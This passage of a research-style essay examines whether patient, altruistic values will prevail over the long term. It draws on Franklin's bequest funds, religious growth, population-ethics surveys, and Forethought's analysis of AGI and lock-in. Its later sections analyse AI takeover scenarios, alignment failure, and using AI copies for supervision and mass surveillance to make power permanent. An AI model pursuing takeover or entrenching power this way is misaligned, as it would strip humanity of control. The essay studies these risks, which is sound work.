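| After about 200 years | $19.8 million | almost $5 million | $2.3 million |

Boston's figures up to 1894 also come from Vierling. Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, gives the Philadelphia total for 1890. According to *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, Philadelphia carried forward what remained of $172,350 after most of it went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science education. The final amounts come from DeLeon. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, used a lower exchange rate and compared a combined $6.5 million with a forecast of $36 million. By that comparison, the two funds ended with 18% of what Franklin had expected.

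Small differences in the growth rate account for most of this. Boston's fund grew at 4.46% a year in its first century, about half a percentage point below the plan, which was enough to leave it 40% short of the planned sum. It then grew at about 4% a year. Philadelphia's fund grew at only about 3% a year before 1890. The money left in 1907 then grew at about 5% a year, as Franklin had hoped, but from a very low base.

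### Where the money went

Some of the shortfall came from the loans. *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* quotes a Mr Minot's account of the Boston fund's early decades. Guarantors had repaid, in whole or in part, at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. By then only about 6% of the fund was out on loan, and nearly all the rest was with a life insurance company.

Borrowers then became scarce as factories replaced workshops and fewer young men passed from apprentice to independent master. The managers in Boston relaxed their rules to admit ordinary mechanics, but *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia* reports that demand for the loans had nearly vanished by the mid-nineteenth century. The managers turned to savings accounts and insurance, which were safe but paid less than Franklin had assumed.

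Officials also took money for other purposes. Schwartz says they diverted huge sums to cover the public debt in Philadelphia and to pay for favoured building projects in Boston. A book review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*, also reports incompetence, missing records and graft. When the first century ended, Franklin's descendants sued for the money in both cities and lost. Boston's managers then fought the city until 1904 over who controlled the fund. The historical accounts don't give the cost of each problem.

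Even perfect management would not have made the funds more influential in their second century. The American economy grew by roughly 6% a year in money terms between the 1890s and 1990, much of it inflation, so a fund earning 5% would have shrunk relative to the economy. Boston's fund earned 4% and shrank faster. Someone who owned shares throughout may have earned more than the economy's growth rate, but Franklin had fixed the interest rate in 1789, and cautious trustees were unlikely to do better on their own.

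### Whether foundations keep to their founders' aims

Value drift, the other danger for a long-lived fund, is harder to measure because it can look like sensible adaptation. Boston stopped lending to tradesmen and used its first payout to build a technical school, which opened in 1908. The city treasurer argued that a trade school would replace apprenticeships. If Franklin wanted to help young people into skilled work, the school did this better than a loan scheme without borrowers, but Boston had abandoned his aim if he wanted to create independent small businessmen, who he thought made good citizens.

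Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, though mostly for home mortgages during the last 50 years. Yenawine told DeLeon that this was closer to what Franklin wanted than Boston's safe investments. Philadelphia arguably respected Franklin's purpose more, but its fund finished with less than half as much money as Boston's. Two funds are too few to establish a pattern, especially when officials raided one more heavily than the other. In the economic models, a fund's purpose has no effect on how fast it grows. Here it probably did have an effect, because a fund that lends to poor young tradesmen bears losses that an insurance policy does not.

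By the end, the money stayed near its purpose in large part because outsiders intervened. In 1990 Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending it on a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. After objections, a court directed most of it to high school graduates entering trades and applied sciences. Massachusetts's highest court ruled that the city and the state should share the money, as Franklin had asked, but the legislature overturned the ruling and gave everything to the technical school.

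Larger foundations have had similar trouble. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its staff did not appreciate the capitalism that paid for their work. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge allowed the Barnes Foundation to move its paintings to central Philadelphia, although the collector Albert Barnes had ordered that they stay exactly where he hung them. We can't estimate a yearly rate of drift, like those assumed in the earlier calculations about patient philanthropy, from these cases because they are famous quarrels. Foundations that quietly do what their founders wanted attract little notice, many that failed early have left no records, and Franklin's funds are well known partly because they lasted.

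### Early Christians and large families

Religions have preserved and spread their values for far longer than any foundation. The estimate mentioned earlier, that Christianity grew by about 40% a decade between AD 40 and AD 350, comes from the sociologist Rodney Stark. Stark guessed that there were 1,000 Christians at the start, but a starting figure of 10,000 would lower the rate only to about 30%. A bigger weakness is that an average rate does not show when or why the growth happened. The last decades of the period include the reign of Constantine, the first Roman emperor to favour Christianity.

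According to Vallinder, Stark gave two reasons for Christianity's growth that were unrelated to imperial favour. Christians nursed one another through the epidemics of AD 165–180 and 249–262, so more of them survived. They also had more children than other Romans and forbade the then-widespread killing of infant girls. Both practices helped the group in the long run without any Christian needing to plan it. This is the kind of selection among values that Christiano describes, but without the foresight he thinks will eventually drive it.

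The growth also had to end soon. At 40% a decade, the number of Christians would have risen from 34 million in AD 350 to more than the whole population of the Roman Empire, perhaps 60 million, in less than 20 years. And although the Church survived, membership figures don't show whether its early members' values survived with it. Medieval Christians condemned lending money at interest, for instance, but most of their successors accept it.

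In 2010, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann made a similar argument about the present. He claimed that some strict religious groups, including the Amish, Hutterites and Haredi Jews, are growing substantially faster than the people around them because they have many children and keep many of them in the faith. Vallinder also cites a 2022 check by Juniewicz, which found that growth may be slowing in some of these groups.

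A small slowdown in growth matters a great deal in such forecasts. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a population, its women have six surviving children on average, and 85% of the children stay. The group multiplies by 2.55 in each generation. If the rest of the population stayed the same size, the group would match it in about 220 years. With three children per woman, this would take about 850 years. With 2.3, the group would shrink, because too few children would stay to replace their parents. Kaufmann's evidence covers only a few generations, in which the groups could rely on modern medicine and the protection of states run mostly by other people. It shows that high fertility and high retention together can spread values quickly, but not that any group can sustain both for centuries.

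### Ploughs and the statistics of persistence

Some economists claim to have found values that lasted much longer than any of these. In a 2013 study that Vallinder cites, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn examined the plough, which requires more upper-body strength than a hoe and so encouraged a division of labour between men and women. They matched records of traditional societies' farming methods with modern data on attitudes and women's work. Societies that had relied on the plough have less equal gender norms today, even though few of their members now farm with one. The same difference appeared among children of immigrants raised in the same country, whether in Europe or the United States. This suggests that families passed the norms on and that local laws or conditions don't fully explain the difference.

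If this is right, a value can last for generations after the circumstances that created it have gone. But the same study is also an example of technology changing values. People did not adopt the plough to shape twenty-first-century gender norms, so patience did not cause this persistence.

The economist Morgan Kelly has objected that neighbouring places in studies of this type are not independent pieces of evidence, because they resemble one another in climate, history, religion and much else. If a study covers 100 societies that fall into ten clusters of nearly identical societies, it has about as much information as a study of ten societies. Its standard errors should be about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten), so a result that seems to be five standard errors from zero is really only 1.6 away, which most researchers would not report as a finding.

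Kelly tested more than two dozen published persistence studies by replacing the historical variable with random numbers that cluster on the map as real data do. In many cases the random numbers explained modern outcomes at least as well as the historical variable had. The plough study is less exposed to this problem because it compares immigrants' children, who live side by side, but their ancestors' homelands still cluster. The problem also applies to the patience survey. Sunde and colleagues compared countries within the same continent and regions within the same country, which should remove part of it. The effects they found within countries were much smaller and are probably more trustworthy.

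### What better copying would have changed

All of this evidence comes from a world in which parents, preachers and trustees pass on values imperfectly. Christiano expects machine intelligence to remove that imperfection, so the historical record cannot show how quickly patient values would spread afterward. It can give some idea of which past failures were due to poor copying and which had other causes.

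If Franklin's trustees had shared his aims exactly, they would not have diverted his money to pay public debts, but they would still have faced his descendants' lawsuits, a legislature with the power to override a court, and an economy that had stopped producing apprentices. Following his instructions more closely would have made matters worse, because the trustees would have kept looking for married tradesmen under 25 when hardly any wanted a loan. A long-lived agent needs to keep its goal fixed while changing its methods freely, and the Boston school shows that it can be hard to tell whether the goal or the methods have changed.

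The strict religious groups come closest in the historical record to copying values reliably, since they have large families and keep most of their children in the faith. Their growth supports Christiano's view that selection becomes much stronger when values pass reliably from one generation to the next. But these groups pass on a particular creed and way of life, partly by closely controlling schooling and limiting contact with outsiders. Those methods would not suit people who want their children to keep questioning what is good.

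## What people want for the distant future, and how good a future it would make

Reliable copying would preserve bad values as well as good ones. Christiano's forecast of a good future therefore depends on what people who care about the distant future want for it.

### Christiano's estimate

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano sets aside everything people want for themselves or for the near term, and expects their remaining preferences to resemble the moral views people express today. These views conflict on many questions, but he thinks they leave room for reflection, and that after reflection the range of views would not be very broad. If people then bargained successfully, he guesses that the outcome, judged by his own values, would be about 10 times worse than the one those values would produce, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

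If a future that followed his values entirely were worth 100 units, the compromise would be worth about 10, and he doubts that it would be worth as little as 0.1. A tenfold loss could happen if people who share his considered values controlled a tenth of all resources and everyone else produced nothing he cares about.

Two of his attitudes make him more optimistic. He cares most about the parts of his values that depend least on the accidents of his life, and other people are more likely to share those. He also believes in reciprocity, so he gives some weight to what his peers want. Someone without these attitudes might judge the same compromise far more harshly.

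He admits that the academics and intellectuals he had in mind may differ from other people even in what they want for the distant future. Researchers have since surveyed much broader groups, but their questions cover only part of what he needed to know.

### Concern for future generations

Most Europeans at least say they care about later generations. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 countries from 2009 to 2011. Interviewers asked whether society needs reforms that benefit future generations, even if they require some sacrifices now. More than 70% agreed in every country except Lithuania, where a smaller majority did, and Latvia, where 48% did.

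People's backgrounds had little to do with their answers. Agreement correlated at 0.03 with right-wing views, 0.07 with age and 0.13 with how high people placed themselves in society, and even the last accounts for less than 2% of the variation. This is mildly reassuring for Christiano, because it suggests that selection for concern about later generations would not put one political side in control of the future.

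But people can agree with such a statement without giving anything up, and it doesn't specify how large the sacrifices are or how distant the generations are. Agreement also varies with the wording, ranging from 25% to 79% in surveys from 1988 and 2008 that asked in other ways about protecting the environment for future generations. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes a stricter test, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, which researchers use to identify people with substantial concern for both near and distant generations. Someone who thinks only of their grandchildren could agree with the European statement but would fail this test.

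### Which populations people prefer

People who care about future generations may still disagree about what a good future would contain. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on this with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans considered worlds that mixed extreme happiness, like falling in love, with extreme suffering, like torture. On average, they thought a world needed about 75% happiness for it to be better that it existed than not.

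This suggests that people give suffering three times as much weight as happiness, but torture may simply be more intense than falling in love. In another experiment, 278 Americans accepted that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. They still required just over 60% happiness on average, although 37% thought 50% or 51% was enough.

People paid surprisingly little attention to how intense the happiness and suffering were. In a third experiment, 356 Americans used a scale on which the best possible happiness was 100 points and very mild happiness was one point, with matching negative numbers for suffering. Someone who added up the points would want 99% of people to be happy if the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme. If the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, 1% would be enough. Participants' average answers were 82% and 62%. Christiano's view that twice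 as many happy people are twice as good relies on this kind of addition.

He gets more support for the claim that creating happy people is good, which some philosophers deny. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), the average rating was 5.1 for an extremely happy person and 3.1 for an extremely unhappy one. Both averages were about one point from the midpoint of 4, a clear difference in each case (effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.75 standard deviations).

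Support for larger populations is weaker. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2017 study by the economist Dean Spears in which only 46% of participants preferred a larger population to a smaller one when everyone in both had equally excellent lives. Worries about overpopulation probably affected the answers. In Caviola and colleagues' later experiments, people valued both total and average welfare. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, but they preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

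Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praised the research but found some results seemingly contradictory, since people gave suffering extra weight in existing populations but not when adding someone new. He also noted that such surveys cannot easily avoid framing effects. The first experiments asked how much happiness makes a world good. If people also required more than 60% suffering before calling a world bad, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and seeing the worlds in between as roughly neutral.

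### Animals and digital minds

Concern for future people may not extend to the other beings a civilisation affects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that the world has three to four times as many farmed land animals as people and about 13 times as many farmed fish. They think the conditions most farmed animals live in make their lives not worth living. People developed factory farming to get meat, and the suffering is a side effect.

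A future civilisation could do something similar with digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think powerful agents may create sentient "tools" for work, experiments or entertainment, and that these could greatly outnumber the agents.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. It asked them whether the overall welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appears. The 52 who answered leaned slightly positive, with a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), but 20% expected a negative balance. The optimists' reasons included deliberate design for happiness, while the pessimists' reasons included neglect and painful training.

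The experts also expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds can have. They predicted moderate support for basic protections from harm but little for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

Experiments with today's systems are hard to interpret. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study by Allen and Caviola in which people could earn more money by harming an AI. The paper describes participants as reluctant to do so, although they did not consider the AI sentient, and many explained that harming it was simply wrong. But they still harmed it in about 60% of rounds on average (1.8 of 3). The paper also points out that people might recognise an AI as sentient and still not care about it, as many do with animals.

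### From stated preferences to real power

People who answer surveys don't control the outcome and have some reason to sound decent. Forethought argues that pressure to conform hides moral disagreement and eventually changes what people believe. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Someone powerful enough to ignore such pressure might behave quite differently from someone who needs other people's approval.

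Great wealth might also make people more generous. Most self-interested desires are easier to satisfy than the desire to do good, so someone with even a weak altruistic preference might spend most of an enormous fortune on doing good. Forethought tests this with a rough calculation. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

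This is weak evidence about their long-term values, because a patient philanthropist would invest now and give later. But it suggests that wealth alone does not make people generous quickly. Even if people eventually spend most of a fortune on desires that are never satisfied, those desires may not be altruistic. Forethought imagines owners who want ever more galaxies as collector's items or shrines to themselves.

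Real power might also make some people more careful. Caviola and colleagues cite a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman (2001) that asked participants to imagine a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give others ten times as much intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests people are less willing to cause suffering than their judgements about whole populations imply. They may be less careful when the suffering is out of sight, as it usually is for people who buy meat.

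### What altruists could do with 1% of resources

Bad or indifferent values among the majority would matter less if Christiano is right that altruists with only 1% of resources would create most of the value.

To see what this requires, suppose that other owners create one unit of value with each unit of resources, while altruists create *k* units. Out of every 100 units of resources, altruists control one and create *k* units of value, and everyone else creates 99. The altruists' part of the total is therefore

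*k*/(*k* + 99),

which is more than half only if *k* is greater than 99.

| Altruists' value per unit of resources (*k*) | Altruists' part of total value | Total value, compared with a future run entirely by altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 99 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |

Christiano's claim about the 1% is less encouraging than it sounds. If altruists with 1% of resources create most of the value, the future is at most 2% as good as one they control completely, as the last column shows. His estimate of a tenfold loss therefore requires altruists to have a larger share, as he expects, or to gain a lot from bargaining. With 10% of resources, altruists would create most of the value whenever *k* was greater than 9.

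A *k* above 99 is plausible if other owners' resources mostly run unconscious machines, as Christiano imagined they might. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect a large *k* even if the machines are conscious. A mind designed to be as happy as possible should produce far more welfare from the same resources than one designed for work.

A much smaller *k* is plausible if ordinary economic activity also creates happy minds. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts thought happier digital minds might be more productive or easier to sell. If a typical worker was a tenth as happy as a mind designed for happiness, and used the same resources, *k* would be only 10. Most experts also doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total digital welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But ten years is very short for Christiano's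 argument, and such a mind might also use 1,000 times the resources.

If other owners do harm, creating one unit of disvalue with each unit of their resources, altruists with 1% of resources would need a *k* above 99 just to make the future's total value positive.

### Shared values and a narrow target

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future agents will probably do more good than harm. They compare what these agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The two sets of preferences could be parallel (future agents want the same things), anti-parallel (they value exactly what we find bad), or orthogonal (they value things we are neutral about).

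Future agents who care about moral reflection will have more knowledge, intelligence and time for it than people today, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents' conclusions to overlap with ours. If values drift instead, they are far more likely to become unrelated to ours than exactly opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that most human preferences about others are positive, although sadism and hatred exist and some of Crawford's fanatics might have plenty of both.

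Their argument is weakest on side effects. Agents who care about something unrelated to welfare could cause terrible suffering without wanting to, as people do through factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a few agents could outweigh this suffering by deliberately creating very happy minds. They conclude that expansion into space would have positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge outcomes by welfare.

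Extrapolating from today's world gives a less certain answer. In one model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space, the result is positive if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought are more worried that the future will contain much less good than it could. In a series of essays from 2025, they argue that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If they are right, it would not be enough for future people to broadly agree with our values. Suppose the value of a future is the product of ten factors, such as how many people exist and how happy they are. If future people achieve 80% of what is possible on each factor, their future is worth only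 about 11% as much as the best one.

People could still reach a narrow target by aiming at it, but Forethought doubts that most powerful people will agree on what to aim for. Today's agreement that health and wealth are good is weak evidence that they will, because health and wealth help people pursue almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will disagree about what to use them for. Reflection might widen the disagreement, just as two people who start together and each pick a direction are still close after walking ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

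Forethought argues that moral facts would not solve the problem, even if they exist. The correct view might seem so strange to most people that they would refuse to act on it, or even to learn what it is. If there are no moral facts, people with different starting points have little reason to agree on which experiences are best or how to produce them.

### Trade between value systems

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a pleasant human civilisation and a small minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted.

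This works because the majority's wants are limited. It works less well between groups that value every additional galaxy as much as the last, since each loses something with every galaxy it gives up. They could still gain by creating something both value, such as minds that are blissful and wise. But if one group's ideal use of a galaxy is worthless to the other, a compromise may be little better than dividing the galaxies between them.

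Altruists might nonetheless do well, because few people today have unlimited wants of this kind. Forethought guesses that altruists might be ten times as common among people with such wants as in the whole population. If 1% of people were altruists and everyone had equal resources, altruists might get about 10% of the universe once people with limited wants had sold their claims. Even if the other buyers produced nothing of value, the future would still have about a tenth of its possible value, as Christiano estimated. But Forethought warns that great wealth and long reflection could give many more people unlimited wants.

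Threats, one of Christiano's exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption, could undo these gains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless an altruist hands over resources. Altruists could lose most of what they own this way even if nobody carries out the threats. If people do carry them out, they could use a small fraction of resources to cause enough suffering to outweigh much of the good. Trade also fails if power belongs to a group so small that nobody in it holds the right values.

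Given these considerations, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5% to 10% of the best possible, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. The new estimate is a factor of 10 to 20 short of the best, surprisingly close to Christiano's. But MacAskill averages over many possible futures, including some in which bargaining fails, while Christiano assumes it succeeds and measures the result against his own values.

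### Suffering in a future that humans control

Writers who prioritize reducing suffering are more pessimistic. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a roughly 70% chance that human expansion into space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations of animals, wars and evolution that contain beings who suffer. Advanced AI might also rely on enormous numbers of small programs that resemble the processes behind pain in our brains.

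Some people hope that humans will rescue suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that living things on a planet use only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run so many minds that total suffering would probably rise, even if every planet it reached had suffering animals to save.

Tomasik's estimate leaves out happiness, so it could be correct even if happiness in the future outweighs suffering by a thousand to one. Whether such a future would be good depends on how much weight suffering deserves. If suffering counts three times as much as equally intense happiness, a population in which 90% of people are happy is still well worth having. Most participants in the population experiments would probably agree with Christiano on this.

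The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws a different conclusion from the same experiments. It argues that because people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, their views imply that preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings should be a priority. Someone could accept this and still expect the future to be good overall. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* goes further by applying the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, which makes the total for today's world negative.

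*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* takes a more hopeful view of human motives, arguing that people are generally lazy rather than evil. They cause suffering when it saves them effort, so suffering should decline as technology provides easier ways to get what they want. For example, meat grown without animals could eventually be cheaper than factory farming. But factory farming was itself a more efficient technology, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. The argument also assumes that the most efficient machines will not suffer, which Tomasik doubts.

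Tomasik thinks an attempt to stop expansion would almost certainly fail, so he prefers a compromise in which people who want to reduce suffering accept expansion if its supporters take more care to prevent suffering. Supporters would give up little if machines that feel no pain could do the same work. If those machines were much less efficient, people who want to reduce suffering would have to offer far more in return.

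## How a transition to advanced AI could fix or replace values

Christiano's forecast requires time as well as decent values. The patient saver in the earlier example took about 230 years to overtake an impatient one, with no interruptions allowed. Several writers think advanced AI could end this process within decades.

### Three kinds of disruption

A disruption can end civilisation, hand power to agents with other values, or fix the values of whoever holds power when it happens.

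In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that human extinction might mostly change who occupies our part of the universe. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If no species did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances were 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if extinction always left the region empty.

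Selection might also favour patience in a civilisation that replaced ours. But Christiano's other premise, that long-term values are decent, would lose its support, because his evidence for it comes from people alive today.

An AI takeover would probably still leave a civilisation. MacAskill expects the AI to keep building and growing after it disempowers or kills humanity. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run must therefore believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. The AI might also be extremely patient, in which case patience would win, as Christiano predicts, but would not lead to the good future he expects.

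Under lock-in, people may stay in charge, but the values in power stop changing. Whether this is good depends on which values they are. If altruists held 5% of influence when lock-in happened, selection could never raise that share, and they might lose even that if somebody else controlled the process. Lock-in can also occur together with an AI takeover, since an AI that took over might fix its own values permanently.

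### How AI could preserve a goal

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that his discussion of lock-in was hand-wavy and lacked an in-depth technical report to support it. He had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who then wrote a full analysis with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

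A constitution or scripture records too little for anyone to be sure what its writers would have thought about a new dilemma. An AGI could store much more about what its makers wanted. They could spend a long time explaining a goal to it and discussing difficult cases, or they might eventually preserve a copy of a human mind and ask that copy for rulings.

Digital storage also makes copying almost perfect. Suppose each copy of a piece of data independently has a one in a million chance of corruption. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is about three in a trillion for three copies and one in 100 quadrillion for five. Regular repairs keep errors from building up, and storing copies in many places protects them from local disasters.

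Perfect storage doesn't rule out value drift, because an AGI has to learn about the world in order to act in it, and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several protections:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
- Several copies hear the evidence in different orders. If they reach different conclusions, something irrelevant is probably influencing them.
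- An AI that has learned a lot during a long task works under the supervision of copies that have learned less, which can stop it from doing anything catastrophic.
- If an argument keeps causing disagreements that the copies cannot resolve, the institution avoids it in future.

An institution that relied heavily on the last of these might halt progress in moral philosophy, and a very cautious one might halt technological progress too.

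The institution also has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would hardly threaten it. The paper cites an estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying human civilisation. AI could also run on nuclear power or stored energy through years without sunlight.

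To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware probably about as powerful as a human brain cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, the cost would drop to 1% of 2022 output in one to four decades. They doubt the institution would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, or from leaving for space and founding a rival there.

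### Why values might stop changing

No government has ever lasted on anything like this scale, but Finnveden and colleagues think that the main causes of past change could disappear.

Rivalry between states can change their values. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and frightened its government into rearming. A world government would face no such pressure. New technology also changes values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop changing values once there was nothing important left to invent, or perhaps earlier if one coalition was already so powerful that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

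Leaders also die, and their successors often disagree with them. AGI need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

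If Sandberg is right, longer lives would do little to keep rulers in power unless they could also prevent rebellion. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A regime that replaced its soldiers, police and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on people who might join a rebellion or stand aside.

### Whether the AI would hold the intended goal

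All of this depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend, which nobody has solved for AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version, in which the AI need not be more intelligent than people. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster but less reliable competitors. Its goal need not match its makers' values perfectly, since they might prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to a long series of human successors who could each drift further away.

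If even this version of alignment proves too difficult, they think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in control. Failing at alignment would therefore lead to an AI takeover instead of a lock-in, and selection among human values would stop in either case. People could still avoid both outcomes by not building AGI, or by keeping AI under control without letting anyone use it to gain permanent power.

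Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that AI could store a goal and defend an institution, but less sure that it could prevent drift. One difficulty is that the concepts in a goal may change meaning. An AI ordered to protect democracy, for instance, would have to decide what that required if citizens could copy themselves before an election. Even so, the researchers think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens powerful enough to overthrow it.

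Lock-in could be possible but unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution they could not later change. Careful moral reflection might also lead everyone to similar conclusions. Institutions that kept reflecting would then end up with similar values, and only those that refused to reflect would keep their original ones.

Vallinder is more worried that people will fix their values too early. Culture contains knowledge that no individual could work out alone. He describes European explorers, stranded in Australia in 1860, who learned from Aboriginal people to make bread from the nardoo plant. They did not know the elaborate preparation that makes it safe and digestible, and some starved. An institution that fixed today's values could make a similar mistake by preserving a rule without the practices that made it work.

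### If nobody stops the competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers the opposite danger, an "evolutionary future" in which competition continues under nobody's control and takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

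Assadi thinks modern experience makes competition look weaker than it is. Most people now live well above subsistence, which leaves them resources to spend on things that bring no competitive advantage. Technology also changes too quickly for the institutions best suited to one period to displace the rest before the next begins. If growth and invention eventually slow, both protections from competition could disappear.

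In his view, an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without a world government, strong agreements between separate powers, or an advantage for defenders so large that they can ignore their rivals. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who compete first and create happiness later, rely on such an advantage.

A world government could form voluntarily if national elites gradually gave up power to global institutions. It could also come from a movement that nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa might have considered only the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. An international project to build AGI might also lead to a world government. Forethought published a series of essays on such projects in January 2026.

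The other way to form a world government is conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. Even then, nuclear weapons might protect the countries left behind. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles might conquer the world without first becoming much richer than its rivals.

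Agreements have sometimes worked without a government to enforce them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s by rotating through numbered fishing spots and monitoring one another. States find this harder because they hide information and cannot bind themselves to keep promises. AI might help if rivals could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In 2015, the winner of a contest to write deceptive code produced nuclear inspection software that looked sound to expert reviewers but would accept fake warheads as real.

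Assadi turns his argument into a minimum probability. Let *g* be the chance of a world government, *a* the chance of strong agreements if there is no world government, and *d* the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

(1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Someone who thinks each of the three chances is 50% must give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 12.5%. If the three chances are equal, each must be above 78% for that minimum to fall below 1%. These figures assume that humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover, so the overall probability is lower.

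Christiano would presumably reject the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable without these protections. He expects continued competition to favour patient people with tolerably good values, a future many people might have chosen. But if Assadi is right that competition could lead somewhere terrible, Christiano faces a dilemma, because a world government that stopped bad values from winning might also stop patient people from gaining influence, and could become a tyranny. Caplan argues that a global tyranny might be unusually stable, since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

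### How temporary power could become permanent

The analysis of AGI institutions describes a finished system, but rulers would not need all of that technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can probably keep power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls the point where this process can sustain itself "lock-in escape velocity".

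A government can last for ever only if it becomes more secure over time. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or just over 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting for ever. If the risk halves with each period, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%.

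MacAskill thinks the process may already be possible, and suggests that the American founders might turn out to have started it. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted for more than two centuries, and if the United States develops superintelligence first, AGI might enforce those values indefinitely.

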